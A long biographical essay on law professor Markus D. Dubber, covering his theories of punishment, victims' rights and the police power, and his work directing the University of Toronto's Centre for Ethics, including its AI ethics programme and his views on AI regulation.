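# Markus D. Dubber: criminal law scholar and director of Toronto's Centre for Ethics

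## Education, the Buffalo years and the move to Toronto, 1984–2016

Markus D. Dubber is a German-born professor of law at the University of Toronto who writes about the history and theory of criminal law and the differences between its American and German forms. Accounts of the ethics of artificial intelligence also mention him, because he directed the university's Centre for Ethics, an interdisciplinary research centre, from 2016 to 2022, started a programme on AI there and co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). For the quarter-century before he turned to AI, he worked mostly on what could entitle a state to punish the people it governs.

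### Two legal traditions

Dubber finished school in Nienburg, in northern Germany, in 1984 with the Abitur, the German university-entrance qualification. According to the CV he has posted at Toronto's law faculty, he earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy from Harvard in 1988 and a law degree from Stanford in 1991. He then spent a year as clerk to Gerald B. Tjoflat, chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and another as a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago. Judges' clerks in the United States are usually recent graduates who research cases and help draft opinions. Normative Orders, a research centre in Frankfurt that lists Dubber among its former fellows, calls him a former judge on its page *Markus D. Dubber*. His CV lists no judgeship, and the error probably comes from the clerkship.

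Dubber's move from Germany to America took him from a civil law country to a common law one. In common law countries, chiefly England and its former colonies, judges' past decisions are a source of law, and students learn by reading cases. In civil law countries, legislatures set the law down in systematic codes, and professors work out the concepts and order behind them. Germans call this work legal science. In a research plan for Normative Orders, Dubber wrote that common law scholars had largely abandoned it, while German jurists had carried on much as they did in the early nineteenth century. He has written for both audiences, in English and German.

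Dubber was still a student when the *Stanford Law Review* published "The Unprincipled Punishment of Repeat Offenders" (1990), his critique of California's habitual criminal statute. He cites the article in *Victims in the War on Crime* (2002) when he describes such a law, which Californians passed by referendum in 1982 as part of a package. The law was meant to incapacitate repeat offenders for as long as possible. "Recidivist Statutes as Arational Punishment" (1995) repeats the complaint in the first article's title, that such punishment is unprincipled.

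"Judicial Positivism and Hitler's Injustice" (1993) concerns the German courts. Legal positivism is the view that a rule counts as law because of where it came from, whatever its merits, and lawyers have argued since 1945 over whether that view left German judges defenceless against Nazi statutes. In *The Sense of Justice*, Dubber (2006) gives reasons to distrust one possible remedy, which is to let judges follow their sense of justice instead. Some Nazi ideologues put the "healthy" feeling of the German people above the written law, including the ban on punishing acts that no statute had forbidden. After the war Hermann Weinkauff, a retired president of West Germany's highest court, held that experienced judges could grasp natural law by intuition, and regretted that so many other people could not. Dubber finds that view undemocratic too.

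"American Plea Bargains, German Lay Judges, and the Crisis of Criminal Procedure" (1997) also concerns who should do the judging. In a plea bargain, the defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence, and no jury of citizens hears the case. Plea bargains settle more than 90 percent of American criminal cases, according to Dubber's 2006 book. German lay judges are ordinary citizens who sit and vote with professional judges, who know far more law than they do.

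### Building a centre at Buffalo

In 1993 Dubber joined the law school of the State University of New York at Buffalo, which made him a full professor in 1999. The University of Toronto's profile page, *Markus Dubber*, credits him with founding the Buffalo Criminal Law Center and most of its related projects. The centre opened in 1996, together with a journal, the *Buffalo Criminal Law Review*. In 1998 he added a master's programme in criminal law for law graduates and a national competition in which students argued mock criminal cases. The journal moved to the University of California Press in 2006 as the *New Criminal Law Review*, and Dubber edited it until 2008.

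The centre's conferences filled the journal's early volumes, and several of them dealt with codes. Each American state has its own criminal law, and Congress has enacted another. By the middle of the twentieth century, many of these were disorganized statutes added to old English case law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, published the Model Penal Code in 1962 to bring some order to them. The Code is a draft for legislatures to copy and has no legal force. Most states borrowed from it, some heavily, when they rewrote their own codes. One part of the Model Penal Code sets out rules that apply to every crime, such as which states of mind make a person guilty and when someone may use force in self-defence. Another defines particular offences, and the rest deals with what the drafters called treatment and correction.

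Dubber wrote a student's guide to the Model Penal Code, published in 2002, with a second edition in 2015 titled *An Introduction to the Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute elected him a member in 2002. He is critical of part of the Code's outlook, though. In *Victims in the War on Crime*, he uses the word "treatmentism" for the idea that the state should treat offenders as doctors treat patients, and he calls the Code the most influential product of the reform movement that held it. In his view, the idea always also allowed the state to lock away offenders it could not cure.

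### Victims without a war on crime

Dubber began to think seriously about victims' rights during a research project with Bernd Schünemann, a legal philosopher in Munich. The project led to a conference of American and German scholars at Buffalo in 1998. Dubber did much of the work on his book *Victims in the War on Crime* during a research year in Munich in 2000–01, and NYU Press has offered it free online since 2021. The book notes that American politicians had justified harsher criminal laws in the name of victims for thirty years. The number of people in prison or jail had risen from about 300,000 in 1970 to more than two million, with another four million on probation, parole or the like. Yet a large share of the cases had no victim. In New York in 1998, one in five sentences to prison or jail was for possessing something, usually drugs or a weapon. Dubber concludes that the war on crime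 used victims as cover for a system that sorts people by how dangerous they seem and removes those it considers dangerous.

Dubber criticizes the victims' rights movement but thinks it got something right. Its campaigns always presented crime as serious violence by one person against another, and he proposes to define crime that way. English law had treated crime as an affront to the king, and American law followed it by treating the state as the injured party. Under Dubber's definition, the injured party is a person whose autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life, has been harmed. The offender has the same capacity, so the state owes respect to both victim and offender.

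Dubber takes his model from the administrative law of crime victim compensation. New Zealand set up the first public fund to compensate crime victims in 1963, California followed in 1965, and every American state now has one. These programmes help victims whether or not anyone catches the offender. Deciding a claim raises the questions of a criminal trial from the victim's side: whether there was a crime, whether it caused the harm, and whether the claimant was innocent. Florida's guidelines cut an award by a quarter if the victim was not wearing a legally required helmet or seat belt, and refused awards to victims "involved in drugs". Dubber objects that a thief who is a victim of theft deserves the same protection and compensation as anyone else.

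He then ranks the state's possible responses to a crime. Often it should do nothing, because the people concerned can cope on their own. If the victim needs help, it should try compensation. Punishment comes last, although he thinks the state must invoke the criminal law for some crimes, such as intentional killing. Even after a conviction, the public finding of guilt may be punishment enough. He is wary of victim impact statements, in which victims tell the sentencing court what the crime did to them. Giving a statement may help a victim recover, but prosecutors can also use it to stir up hatred of the defendant. He suggests, among other things, allowing only written statements from direct victims, which would exclude such statements from murder cases.

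How much of criminal law this view would remove depends on the definition of crime. If a crime has to be a deliberate attempt by one person to subdue another, criminal law no longer covers possession, negligence or crimes by corporations. Yet a worker who loses both legs because a company ignored a safety rule has lost a good deal of autonomy, whether or not anybody intended it. Dubber answers that, for the victim, harm willed by another person differs in kind from accidental harm, and that other branches of law can make accident victims whole. The first claim is partly an empirical one about how people experience injury, and someone who doubts it has little reason to accept so narrow a criminal law.

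### Empathy and the sense of justice

Dubber had said in his book on victims that judges, jurors and the public should identify with both victim and offender as persons, but he had not said much about how people do this. In *The Sense of Justice*, also free online since 2021, he tries to explain it.

Dubber opens with the murder case against Ernest Avants, a member of the Ku Klux Klan. In 1967 a Mississippi jury acquitted Avants of killing Ben Chester White, a Black farmhand, and in 2003 a federal jury convicted him on the same evidence. The obvious reading is that the first jury felt for Avants and not for White, though Dubber admits in a note that the jury was biracial, which complicates the story. He also worries that the second jury reached the correct verdict through the wrong kind of identification, since by 2003 a Klansman was the outsider and the jurors may have been getting rid of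 an embarrassing relic.

Dubber defines the sense of justice as "the ability and willingness to recognize others as equal and rational persons", and to treat them accordingly by seeing their situation from their position. He uses "empathy" to mean only this act of imagining oneself in another's place. I remain aware that you and I are different people, but I set aside your race, your class, and whether you belong to my family or my town. I recognise that you, like me, can govern your own life, and on that basis I imagine being in your position. I judge only after that, by applying principles of justice to what happened. Empathy doesn't settle the verdict, so a juror can see the case through the defendant's eyes and still convict.

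Sympathy is different because it means taking someone's side. Within a family the two occur together, since feeling a sister's injury already means being angry at whoever caused it. This is why relatives of the accused or the victim don't sit on juries. Skill at reading other people isn't enough either. Dubber remarks that sadists and con men seem to have plenty of it, but they don't recognize the other person as an equal.

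He separates respect from pity in the same way. Pity, on an account he traces through Aristotle, Rousseau and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, rests on the thought that the same misfortune could happen to me. Often it couldn't happen to me. White Americans will not suffer racism, and if justice depended on their fearing it, it would fail the people who suffer it. Respect doesn't depend on expecting the same misfortune. Following Kant, Dubber bases it on the capacity for self-government, which the rich and the poor, the guilty and the innocent all share.

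In Dubber's account, a criminal court has no reason to see an injury as a wrong unless it empathizes with the victim, and no reason to limit what it does to the offender unless it empathizes with him too. He gives evidence that American practice often blocks one or the other kind of empathy. A manual for prosecutors in Dallas told them to keep minority jurors off juries because such jurors "almost always empathize with the accused". Judges in death penalty cases have told juries to put aside all sympathy and sentiment, which he thinks excludes the one emotional response the task requires.

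Kindness can also fail the test. The Quakers and other Christians who reformed Philadelphia's prisons in the late eighteenth century sympathized most with imprisoned debtors, who resembled them, and lost their zeal once the debtors were gone. Dubber argues that givers can withdraw charity, whereas a prisoner with rights has a claim.

Dubber himself raises a difficulty by quoting Kant, who said that fellow feeling grows colder as it widens to take in everyone. A juror who disregards everything that makes a defendant familiar may feel very little for that person. Dubber replies that respect binds us whether or not we feel warmly. That explains what we owe others but leaves open what will move an actual juror, and he admits that seeing an offender as a person is a constant struggle. He also says that a dog's pain may touch us, but that the dog is not an object of moral empathy because it cannot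 govern itself. Neither can an infant or a person with advanced dementia, so any account that bases respect on self-government has to explain what we owe them.

### Toronto

Dubber spent the academic year 2007–08 as a visiting fellow at Toronto's Centre for Ethics, years before he became its director. He came as a theorist of punishment and gave two talks: "Punishment Between Law and Police" in September and "Victimhood and Personhood" the following April. He had already published *The Police Power* (2005), a history of the state's broadest power to regulate. In 2009 he left Buffalo for a professorship at Toronto's Faculty of Law.

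There he named his approach critical analysis of law. It combines legal doctrine, history and other disciplines to test whether a use of state power is legitimate. A workshop series under that title began in 2010, and in 2013 he and his colleague Simon Stern founded a free online journal, *Critical Analysis of Law*.

He also edited *The Handbook of Comparative Criminal Law* (2010) with Kevin Heller and the 1,232-page *Oxford Handbook of Criminal Law* (2014) with the German scholar Tatjana Hörnle. He was the founding editor-in-chief for law in Oxford University Press's handbook programme from 2012 to 2017, and he co-edited two more Oxford handbooks, on legal history and European legal history, both published in 2018.

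In September 2014 the Royal Society of Canada and Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation awarded him the Konrad Adenauer Research Prize, worth €50,000. He spent parts of the summers of 2014, 2015 and 2016 at an institute for advanced study attached to Frankfurt's university. His project there, as he described it for Normative Orders, was a form of legal scholarship that common law and civil law countries could share.

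## His theory of the police power and punishment, 2002–2025

The project Dubber took to Frankfurt rested on a distinction he had been working out since the early 2000s, between two ways a state can govern. It can treat people as equals to whom it owes a justification, which Dubber calls law. Or it can manage them as a householder manages a household, for the good of the whole and as he sees fit, which Dubber calls police. The word extends well beyond police officers in American law, where "police power" means a state's broad power to regulate people and things for the sake of public health, safety, order and welfare. It covers quarantines, zoning rules and, on the orthodox view, criminal law.

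### From the household to the state

Dubber (2025), in *New Legal Science in the Dual Penal State*, begins with classical Athens. The head of a household there ruled its people, animals and goods at his own discretion. Only prudence limited him, and writers such as Xenophon offered advice on it. Slave owners in the American South later had similar manuals. Outside the household, the same men met as equals and governed one another. The two kinds of rule depended on each other, because only a man who ruled a household could take part in governing the city.

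Kings then extended household rule to the realm. The legal historian Christopher Tomlins traces this argument through the Middle Ages in *To Improve the State and Condition of Man* (2005), a long review of Dubber's book *The Police Power*. Members of a household owed its head loyalty in return for protection. The king absorbed the smaller households into his own, and their heads became his subjects. On Dubber's account, criminal law grew out of household discipline, and a felony was originally a breach of loyalty. When a servant killed his master or a wife killed her husband, English law treated the crime as petty treason. Whipping was part of the same discipline, since it lowered the offender before the master.

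In 1769 William Blackstone, who wrote the most influential account of English law, described public police as the domestic order of the kingdom. Subjects were to behave "like members of a well-governed family" and keep to their stations. His list of offences against this order included breaking quarantine, marrying in secret and being idle.

The American Revolution removed the king but left the police power in place. Delaware's declaration of rights of 1776 gave the people of the state the sole right to regulate its "internal Police". In the License Cases of 1847, which concerned state controls on selling liquor, Chief Justice Roger Taney said that a state's police powers were simply those of any sovereign, "the power to govern men and things within the limits of its dominion". Dubber took the title of his 2004 article, *The Power to Govern Men and Things*, from this phrase. In 1851 the highest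 court of Massachusetts upheld a penalty against a man whose wharf in Boston Harbor broke a statutory limit, but said the power's boundaries were difficult to mark. Dubber thinks this vagueness is essential to the power, because someone responsible for the welfare of a household can't list in advance everything he may have to do.

Meanwhile, Enlightenment thinkers, above all Rousseau and Kant, had come to attribute the capacity for autonomy to every person, whereas in Athens it had belonged to householders. If they were right, nobody is merely an object for others to manage, and a state that uses force against someone must justify it to that person. The German terms for this contrast are *Rechtsstaat* (law state) and *Polizeistaat* (police state). Dubber holds that police survived beside law instead of being replaced by it, and that modern states govern in both ways at once.

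The historian Jill Lepore brought this account to a much wider readership in "The Invention of the Police", published in *The New Yorker* in 2020. Dubber now quotes her summary that people are equals under the rule of law but "under the rule of police, we are not".

### Possession as law and as police

Dubber's most developed example is the crime of possessing something, such as drugs or a weapon. He wrote about it in "Policing Possession: The War on Crime and the End of Criminal Law" (2002) and returned to it in the 2025 essay.

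Suppose officers stop a car with four people in it and find a pistol in the glove compartment. A lawyer who takes the principles of criminal law seriously will ask what any of the four did. A crime normally requires an act and a guilty state of mind, and having a thing is not obviously an act. The four could possess the gun without touching it, because courts recognise "constructive" possession, meaning control over something one isn't holding, and several people can possess one object jointly. The wrong may be failing to get rid of the gun, but that is an omission, which the state usually punishes only when the person had a duty to act.

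The Model Penal Code deals with the difficulty by declaring that possession is an act, which Dubber calls a fiat. The Code also requires that the person knowingly acquired the thing or knew about it for long enough to give it up, but this answers only part of the complaint. Some statutes let a jury presume guilty knowledge or a plan to use the weapon, so the prosecution may not have to prove what was in anyone's mind. Nobody has fired the pistol or threatened anyone with it. To convict the four of attempted robbery, a prosecutor would have to show that they had gone some way towards committing one, yet a possession charge can succeed before they have even begun to prepare. Whether the gun is illegal may also depend on who has it, since the law exempts some people, such as police officers, because of their status.

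These oddities make sense from the standpoint of police. A householder wants to know who is dangerous and how to remove the danger, and a possession offence helps with both. Dubber describes it as a "sweep, gateway, and fallback offence". One search can sweep up everybody in a car, and the arrests can open the way to further investigation. If prosecutors suspect a robbery they can't prove, they can fall back on charging possession of the gun. Vagrancy laws used to serve this purpose by allowing officers to arrest people for being idle or suspicious, but in 1972 the US Supreme Court struck one down as too vague. A possession charge requires an object, which makes it look more like an ordinary crime, and Dubber considers it the more effective tool.

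This explains why a state might put up with offences that fit its own principles so badly, but it doesn't show that every possession offence is only an exercise of the police power. A ban on keeping nerve gas at home could probably be justified even to the person who wanted to keep it. Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about possession offences in general. Dubber cites both Andrew Ashworth, who has criticised possession offences based on risk as unfair, and Gideon Yaffe, who has defended criminal possession. How a particular statute works depends on whom officers search and what prosecutors do with the charge, which can't be learned from the wording of the offence. Dubber's method requires this kind of evidence, because he wants scholars to study investigation, prosecution and sentencing together with the legal rules.

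He also describes other institutions as both law and police. As law, a jury lets offender and victim judge themselves indirectly, through fellow citizens who imagine being in their places with the empathy he had described in *The Sense of Justice*. As police, the jury helped kings establish their rights at the expense of lesser lords. A plea bargain can let the accused take part in deciding her own case, but it can also give a prosecutor discretion that no court reviews. The abstract in Legal History Blog's *Dubber on the Criminal Process in the Dual Penal State* (2017) presents law and police as "parallel perspectives" on criminal process, so both descriptions may fit a single case.

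### The penal paradox

In *The Dual Penal State* (2018), Dubber applies the distinction to punishment in Germany and the United States. He begins by pointing out that states which call themselves liberal produce mass imprisonment, Guantánamo Bay and racialised police violence. Such a state bases its authority on the autonomy of its people, but uses violence against that autonomy when it punishes. In *Markus D Dubber, The Dual Penal State*, a review for an Australian law journal, James Monaghan (2019) explains that Dubber calls this the penal paradox and finds both countries in "states of denial" about it.

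Dubber thinks German scholars saw the paradox but wrongly concluded that someone had solved it. They give most of the credit to Paul Johann Anselm Feuerbach, one of the founders of German criminal law science in the early nineteenth century. Their successors could then refine the doctrine without asking whether punishment is legitimate. Dubber describes several habits of argument that keep scholars from reopening that question. They repeat slogans, attach labels and build classifications. They also treat legal answers as facts about the nature of things, a habit he calls ontologism.

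German sentencing shows how much a legal label can matter. Courts can order preventive detention for certain dangerous offenders, to begin after they have served their prison terms. Although the offenders remain locked up, German law classes this detention as a measure to protect the public, not as a punishment, so the principle that there can be no punishment without guilt doesn't govern it in the same way.

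According to Dubber, Americans never saw the paradox. Their revolution produced a new theory of government but no new theory of punishment. *The Dual Penal State á la Markus Dirk Dubber*, a 2019 review by the Finnish criminal law professor Kimmo Nuotio, quotes the line "There was no American Beccaria, no American Bentham, no American Feuerbach." Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham were reformers who had asked what could justify punishment at all.

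Thomas Jefferson, who drafted the Declaration of Independence in 1776, is the obvious candidate for the missing American. His 1779 bill on crimes and punishments would have ended the death penalty in Virginia for most of the crimes that carried it. But Dubber reads the bill as a continuation of the older system, in which a sovereign disciplines the members of his household. Parts of the text support him. The bill kept petty treason as a separate crime. It would also have shipped enslaved people abroad, to remain in slavery there, for offences that would send a free person to forced labour on public works. Dubber also traces the police view to the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in 1865 "except as a punishment for crime".

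The Model Penal Code is harder to fit into Dubber's theory. Its drafters defined with some care what makes a person guilty, and a defendant can use those definitions to contest his guilt. Dubber puts the Code in the same line of descent because its drafters also hoped that a "criminal science" would show the state how to correct offenders. This is the treatmentism he had attacked in his book on victims. If a sentence is meant to cure or contain a dangerous person, its length depends on how dangerous he seems, and officials needn't justify it to him as a response to what he did. The Code therefore supports Dubber's claim that law and police exist side by side, but it is weaker evidence that Americans never thought about the limits of punishment.

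### Can law control police?

Tomlins admired *The Police Power* as a history but found it less convincing as a criticism of the present. He was not a neutral reader, because Dubber had criticised scholars, including Tomlins, who found something democratic in the way Americans used the idea of police after the Revolution.

Tomlins argues that the line between law and police is more philosophical than historical. In practice the two keep mixing. American judges did more than anyone else to define and justify the police power, so in one sense police was already inside the law. Dubber traces the history of police over many centuries but has no comparable history of law as autonomy, and he admits that someone still has to write it. Tomlins concludes that Dubber is judging what police has been by what law ought to be.

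One of Tomlins's examples comes from Dubber's own book. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakery workers' hours because it interfered with their freedom to make contracts. Progressives accused the judges of writing free-market economics into the Constitution. Dubber defends the Court's aim, though not its method, because the Court made a state justify a use of the police power. But he also suggests another reading, in which the legislature was protecting the bakers' autonomy against employers with far more bargaining power, and the Court prevented it from doing so. Tomlins takes this as a sign that the two categories are less distinct than Dubber's argument requires.

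Tomlins also doubts that law can be trusted to overcome police. He draws on the German critic Walter Benjamin, who argued in 1921 that violence creates law and then preserves it. Benjamin tried to keep law and police apart, but Tomlins, following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, thinks he failed and that both depend on the same violence. Tomlins adds that autonomy for some people has always depended on the policing of others. Dubber opens and closes his book with Jefferson's plan to revise Virginia's criminal law on the principles of the Declaration. Tomlins replies that Jefferson owned slaves and, as governor in 1781, recommended taking men who resisted taxes "out of their Beds, singly and without Noise". He calls Dubber's faith in law an "act of hope" and fears that the hope is vain.

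By 2018 Dubber was describing law and police as "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for deliberately simplified models that are used to examine real cases but match none exactly. Monaghan reports that Dubber uses the pair to criticise present-day state power and doesn't claim to be writing "authoritative" legal history. Dubber does not appear to have offered this as a reply to Tomlins. Monaghan draws no connection between them, and the 2025 essay doesn't cite the review. Dubber and Tomlins had continued to work together and co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of Legal History* (2018).

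Treating law and police as ideal types answers much of the historical objection, mostly by conceding it. Ideal types aren't expected to exist in pure form, so a statute that mixes law and police doesn't undermine the distinction. Dubber had been moving toward this position for some time. In *Policing the Rechtsstaat*, their introduction to a 2008 collection that included a chapter by Tomlins, Dubber and Mariana Valverde wrote that police powers are "neither despotic nor democratic" and can be both at once. They noted that the same power had served oppressive rulers and supported measures to protect American workers against the power of capital.

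Some of Dubber's claims, however, are about the past. If American punishment did not descend from household discipline, the second half of *The Dual Penal State* would be undermined, even if his categories are tools. On Jefferson, at least, he has moved closer to his critic. Tomlins found that Dubber held up Jefferson's revision of Virginia's criminal law as an inspiration in 2005, but in 2018 Dubber used it as evidence for the persistence of police.

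The doubt about trusting law is harder to answer with ideal types. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take private homes for a redevelopment meant to benefit the local economy. Dubber and Valverde observe that the majority and the dissenters, though sharply divided, both assumed that courts could enforce virtually no limits on the police power. Dubber has also been pessimistic about criminal courts. Tomlins quotes an essay in which he wrote that traditional rules of criminal law survive mainly in university teaching and theory, "largely untouched by the reality of the criminal process". Critics can use a standard of autonomy to explain what is wrong with a prison sentence, but the prisoner still needs a court that will apply it.

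### New Legal Science

Dubber addresses his more recent proposals chiefly to scholars. They grew out of the project he had described for Normative Orders. *New Legal Science and the Dual Penal State*, an undated early draft, had the subtitle "Toward Law as a Global Discipline". He dropped "global" from the title of the version published in February 2025 and wrote instead about overcoming the parochialism of legal scholarship. The Bergen Journal of Criminal Law & Criminal Justice, which published the essay, included a forum on it in a special issue in October 2026.

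Dubber wants a middle course between the German habit of legal science and the American taboo on it. He lists many complaints against each side, without vouching for all of them. They include "pseudo-botanist taxonomism" and arrogance towards other disciplines on the German side, and on the American side "critique fetishism", the habit of producing critique after critique and building little. Each list ends with a crisis that scholars failed to meet, Nazi rule in Germany and the war on crime in the United States after 1968.

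New Legal Science would examine a legal system in two ways. Scholars would check whether its rules, institutions and practices are consistent with one another and whether officials comply with them. They would also test them against the principle that is supposed to make state power legitimate, which in a liberal state is the autonomy of every person. Legal scholars have long looked for consistency, but Dubber wants them to make legitimacy their central concern and to begin with criminal law. He argues that excellent rules for commercial contracts matter little if the state takes people's liberty or lives without legitimate authority.

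The method is the critical analysis of law that he had been promoting at Toronto. He insists that it include doctrine, which he thinks interdisciplinary scholars have dismissed too quickly. A companion project, the New Police Science he had launched with Valverde in a 2006 book, would study the state as a manager of people and resources.

Because the science would involve so many disciplines, it would need a common question to hold it together, and that question depends on Dubber's definition of law. He concedes that the definition is contestable and restricts it to states that profess the rule of law. Scholars who think preventing harm is what justifies punishment could apply the same test with a different principle and approve of much that he condemns. Dubber doesn't settle that dispute in his essay, but he does rule out assuming from the start that punishment is legitimate. He warns that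 a science that exists to justify present practice is at least as dangerous as one that merely describes it.

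## Directing the Centre for Ethics and turning to AI, 2016–2022

In 2016 Dubber became director of the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics, where he could bring together far more disciplines than he had at the law school. He had been a visiting fellow there in 2007–08. The Centre belongs to the Faculty of Arts and Science. Its founding director, the political theorist Melissa Williams, ran it from 2005 to 2010, and five others led it between her and Dubber, three of them as interim or acting directors. The Centre lists all six as philosophers or political scientists, so Dubber was the first director from the law faculty.

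The Centre took a broad view of ethics from the start. In 2006 it enrolled professors of medicine, religion, management, education and law as associates, alongside the philosophers. An undated directory entry, CIERA's *Centre for Ethics*, describes the Centre's work as both theoretical and practical, and lists bioethics, business ethics and the ethics of public life as practical areas.

Dubber kept the Centre's broad scope but was less interested in ethics specialists, preferring speakers who would think about the ethical problems in their own fields. He told the University of Toronto Faculty of Arts & Science that in ethics "everyone is an expert and no one is an expert". In a welcome message, he invited the public to join conversations on subjects from assisted suicide to the songwriter Leonard Cohen. His audiences included people who worked down the street and "the guy who comes for the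 pizza".

In May 2017 the Centre launched *C4eJournal*, an online journal that Dubber founded and edited. Its first article, by Clifford Ando, was about the Roman peace and the ethics of empire and came out of a lecture at the Centre the month before (Centre for Ethics, *C4eJournal goes live with lead article by Clifford Ando*, 2017). The journal later also carried videos of talks.

### A meeting at a choir performance

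The Centre came to AI through a chance meeting. At a performance by his daughter's choir, Dubber ran into Ajay Agrawal, another parent and a professor at Toronto's business school. Agrawal had founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme that helps new companies grow, many of which use AI. Sorensen (2017), a reporter for the university's news service, describes the meeting in *The conscience of AI*. Dubber soon began attending the lab's events to hear what ethical questions its companies faced. He came to think that computer scientists wanted to discuss such questions but often lacked the experience or framework to do so. Dubber lists himself as the lab's ethicist from 2017 on.

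That autumn he opened the Centre's speaker series with Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell and a Toronto graduate. About 80 people came, more than double the usual number. In *Moral Responsibility, Blameworthiness, and Intention*, Halpern (2017) sought formal definitions of three concepts that criminal lawyers constantly debate and that were close to Dubber's own work on punishment.

Dubber turned the single talk into a series, Ethics of AI in Context, and by late October he had five talks and a waiting list. In *Respect and the Artificial Other*, Kingwell (2017) asked what part personhood, respect and sympathy should play in relations between people and AI. Dubber had used the same concepts in *The Sense of Justice* to explain what a court owes victims and offenders. Another talk, *AI in Medicine*, was by the neurosurgeon Sunit Das, later one of Dubber's co-editors on *The Oxford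 Handbook of Ethics of AI*. AI might spot the early signs of a stroke on a scan or choose a cancer patient's next drug, but Das (2017) pointed out that it also raises questions about transparency, judgment and responsibility, on which medicine's place in society depends.

On 24 October the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith spoke about the difference between reckoning, roughly calculation, and judgment. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith (2017) argued that any system people were likely to build, given what they understood at the time, would only reckon. Its output could have ethical consequences, but it could not deliberate about ethics, because that takes judgment.

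### From a speaker series to a lab

The Centre added a second series, Ethics in the City, early in 2018. It opened with a panel on Sidewalk Toronto, a proposal by a sister company of Google to build a neighbourhood full of digital technology on the city's waterfront. Mariana Valverde, who had edited two books on the police power with Dubber, urged the company and its public partner, Waterfront Toronto, to release their agreement. Another panellist, Waterfront Toronto vice-president Kristina Verner, announced that the agreement would soon be public.

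By the autumn of 2018 the Centre had three research fellowships in AI and ethics and a graduate course on the subject. Sorensen (2018), in *U of T's Centre for Ethics speeds ahead*, called the AI programme very much Dubber's own idea. Dubber also arranged what he called flash events at short notice when something was in the news.

One of these, on 28 September, dealt with the Canadian government's use of automated decisions about immigrants and refugees. Petra Molnar, a researcher at the law faculty's International Human Rights Program, discussed a report that the programme and the university's Citizen Lab had released that week. The Centre for Ethics' announcement, *Bots at the Gate* (2018), described immigration as a system that was already highly discretionary and could become a laboratory for high-risk experiments. Non-citizens often have weaker legal protection and less money to defend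 their rights. The announcement doesn't mention Dubber's theory of the state, but official discretion over people in that position is close to what he calls police.

Another event covered predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. E.G. Rajan, the president of an Indian technology company, spoke and was joined by the sociologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat. The Centre returned to both subjects. *Immigration, Iris Scanning and iBorderCTRL* (Molnar, 2019) covered AI lie detectors at European borders. *To Surveil and Predict* (Robertson, Khoo and Song, 2020) examined algorithmic policing in Canada from a human rights standpoint. In January 2022, *Algorithmic Policing Policies through a Human Rights and Substantive Equality Lens* (Thomasen, Dunn and Robertson, 2022) examined the Toronto police board's AI policy.

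It isn't clear when the Ethics of AI Lab began. The Centre for Ethics dates the Lab's work from 2017, the year of the first talks, while Dubber gives 2018 as the start of his term as its founding director. But in autumn 2018 he still described an AI ethics lab as something he hoped to create. The Centre probably later gave the name to a programme that was already running.

His plan for the lab included more fellowships and courses, an annual conference, and placements for students in academic or commercial AI research. Much of this happened. The lab had a postdoctoral fellow and graduate fellows, and undergraduates could take courses on the future of work and on bias in medicine. It held a workshop for the Handbook in 2019 and at least one conference in each of the next three years, on subjects such as automation and work, transparency online, and trust.

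In 2020 Dubber also founded the Race, Ethics + Power Project at the Centre. In May 2022 the Lab and the project sponsored a conference on law and Afrofuturism, a movement in art and thought that imagines Black futures, often through science fiction.

### Judgment before rules

Dubber gave his views on AI in the two articles by Sorensen. Both are short and come from the university's news service, which had an interest in promoting the Centre, and they paraphrase some of his most important claims.

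He thought AI attracted philosophers because its makers were trying to recreate human judgment, and might even improve on it. As far as he could tell, people were rediscovering old questions about what judgment is. Sorensen gives the example of a self-driving car that must either endanger its passengers or hit a crowd of pedestrians. Philosophers had long discussed a similar choice, the trolley problem, in which a bystander can send a runaway train down a track with one person on it or a track with five.

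The comparison is only partly helpful because, unlike a bystander making one choice in an emergency, a carmaker decides in advance for thousands of strangers and then has to sell the car. Sorensen cites a survey in which people favoured sacrificing the driver but said they would be unlikely to buy a car that did so. A manufacturer who followed the majority's moral view might lose customers to one who ignored it. Only a rule binding every manufacturer would remove that disadvantage, and Dubber didn't expect much from rules.

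According to Sorensen, Dubber said that most rules would be outdated long before they came into force and would probably be hard to apply to real problems. He preferred professional ethics, which meant that the people who build and use AI should exercise judgment in their daily work. He said this came down to empathy, moral judgment and the duties that professionals owe others. He found it disquieting that "what's left is you and your attempt to do the right thing".

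Empathy had also been the basis of good judgment in *The Sense of Justice*, but jurors hear from both sides and apply law that someone else has made. Dubber was asking engineers to use empathy without most of those supports. His remedy was for researchers, entrepreneurs and others to meet and talk at the Centre, where they would get used to seeing a problem from other points of view.

He thought public universities should host these discussions, especially when technology companies were paying leading researchers salaries in the millions. Toronto had experts in AI, medicine, law and the humanities, and the provincial government was across the street. He suggested that the university "could become the conscience of AI", and in June 2018 he gave a lecture to alumni called "The Conscience of AI".

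Dubber told Sorensen a year later that the Centre was trying to help people understand the questions. He did not want it to supply answers, though its speakers were free to do so. According to *Report says use of AI could be violating human rights* (Macnab, 2018), the report that Molnar discussed at the Centre called for independent oversight and carefully developed standards for the government's use of AI.

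### What later laws suggest

The European Union has since passed the kind of rules Dubber doubted, and the history of its AI Act partly supports his doubts. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 without separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and European lawmakers had to add a chapter on such models before they adopted the Act in 2024. One provision in that chapter could become outdated quickly, because it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and developers may learn to build equally powerful models with fewer.

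But the lawmakers fixed the gap before the Act came into force and gave the Commission power to adjust the threshold. Other parts of the Act deal with what people do with AI, whatever the technology. Article 5, for instance, bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, and that ban still applies as models improve. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both leave developers to work out many of the details, which makes the laws easier to apply to new systems. So "most rules" was too sweeping, but Dubber was right that rules don't remove the need for judgment, because someone at the company still has to decide which risks are serious and what to do about them.

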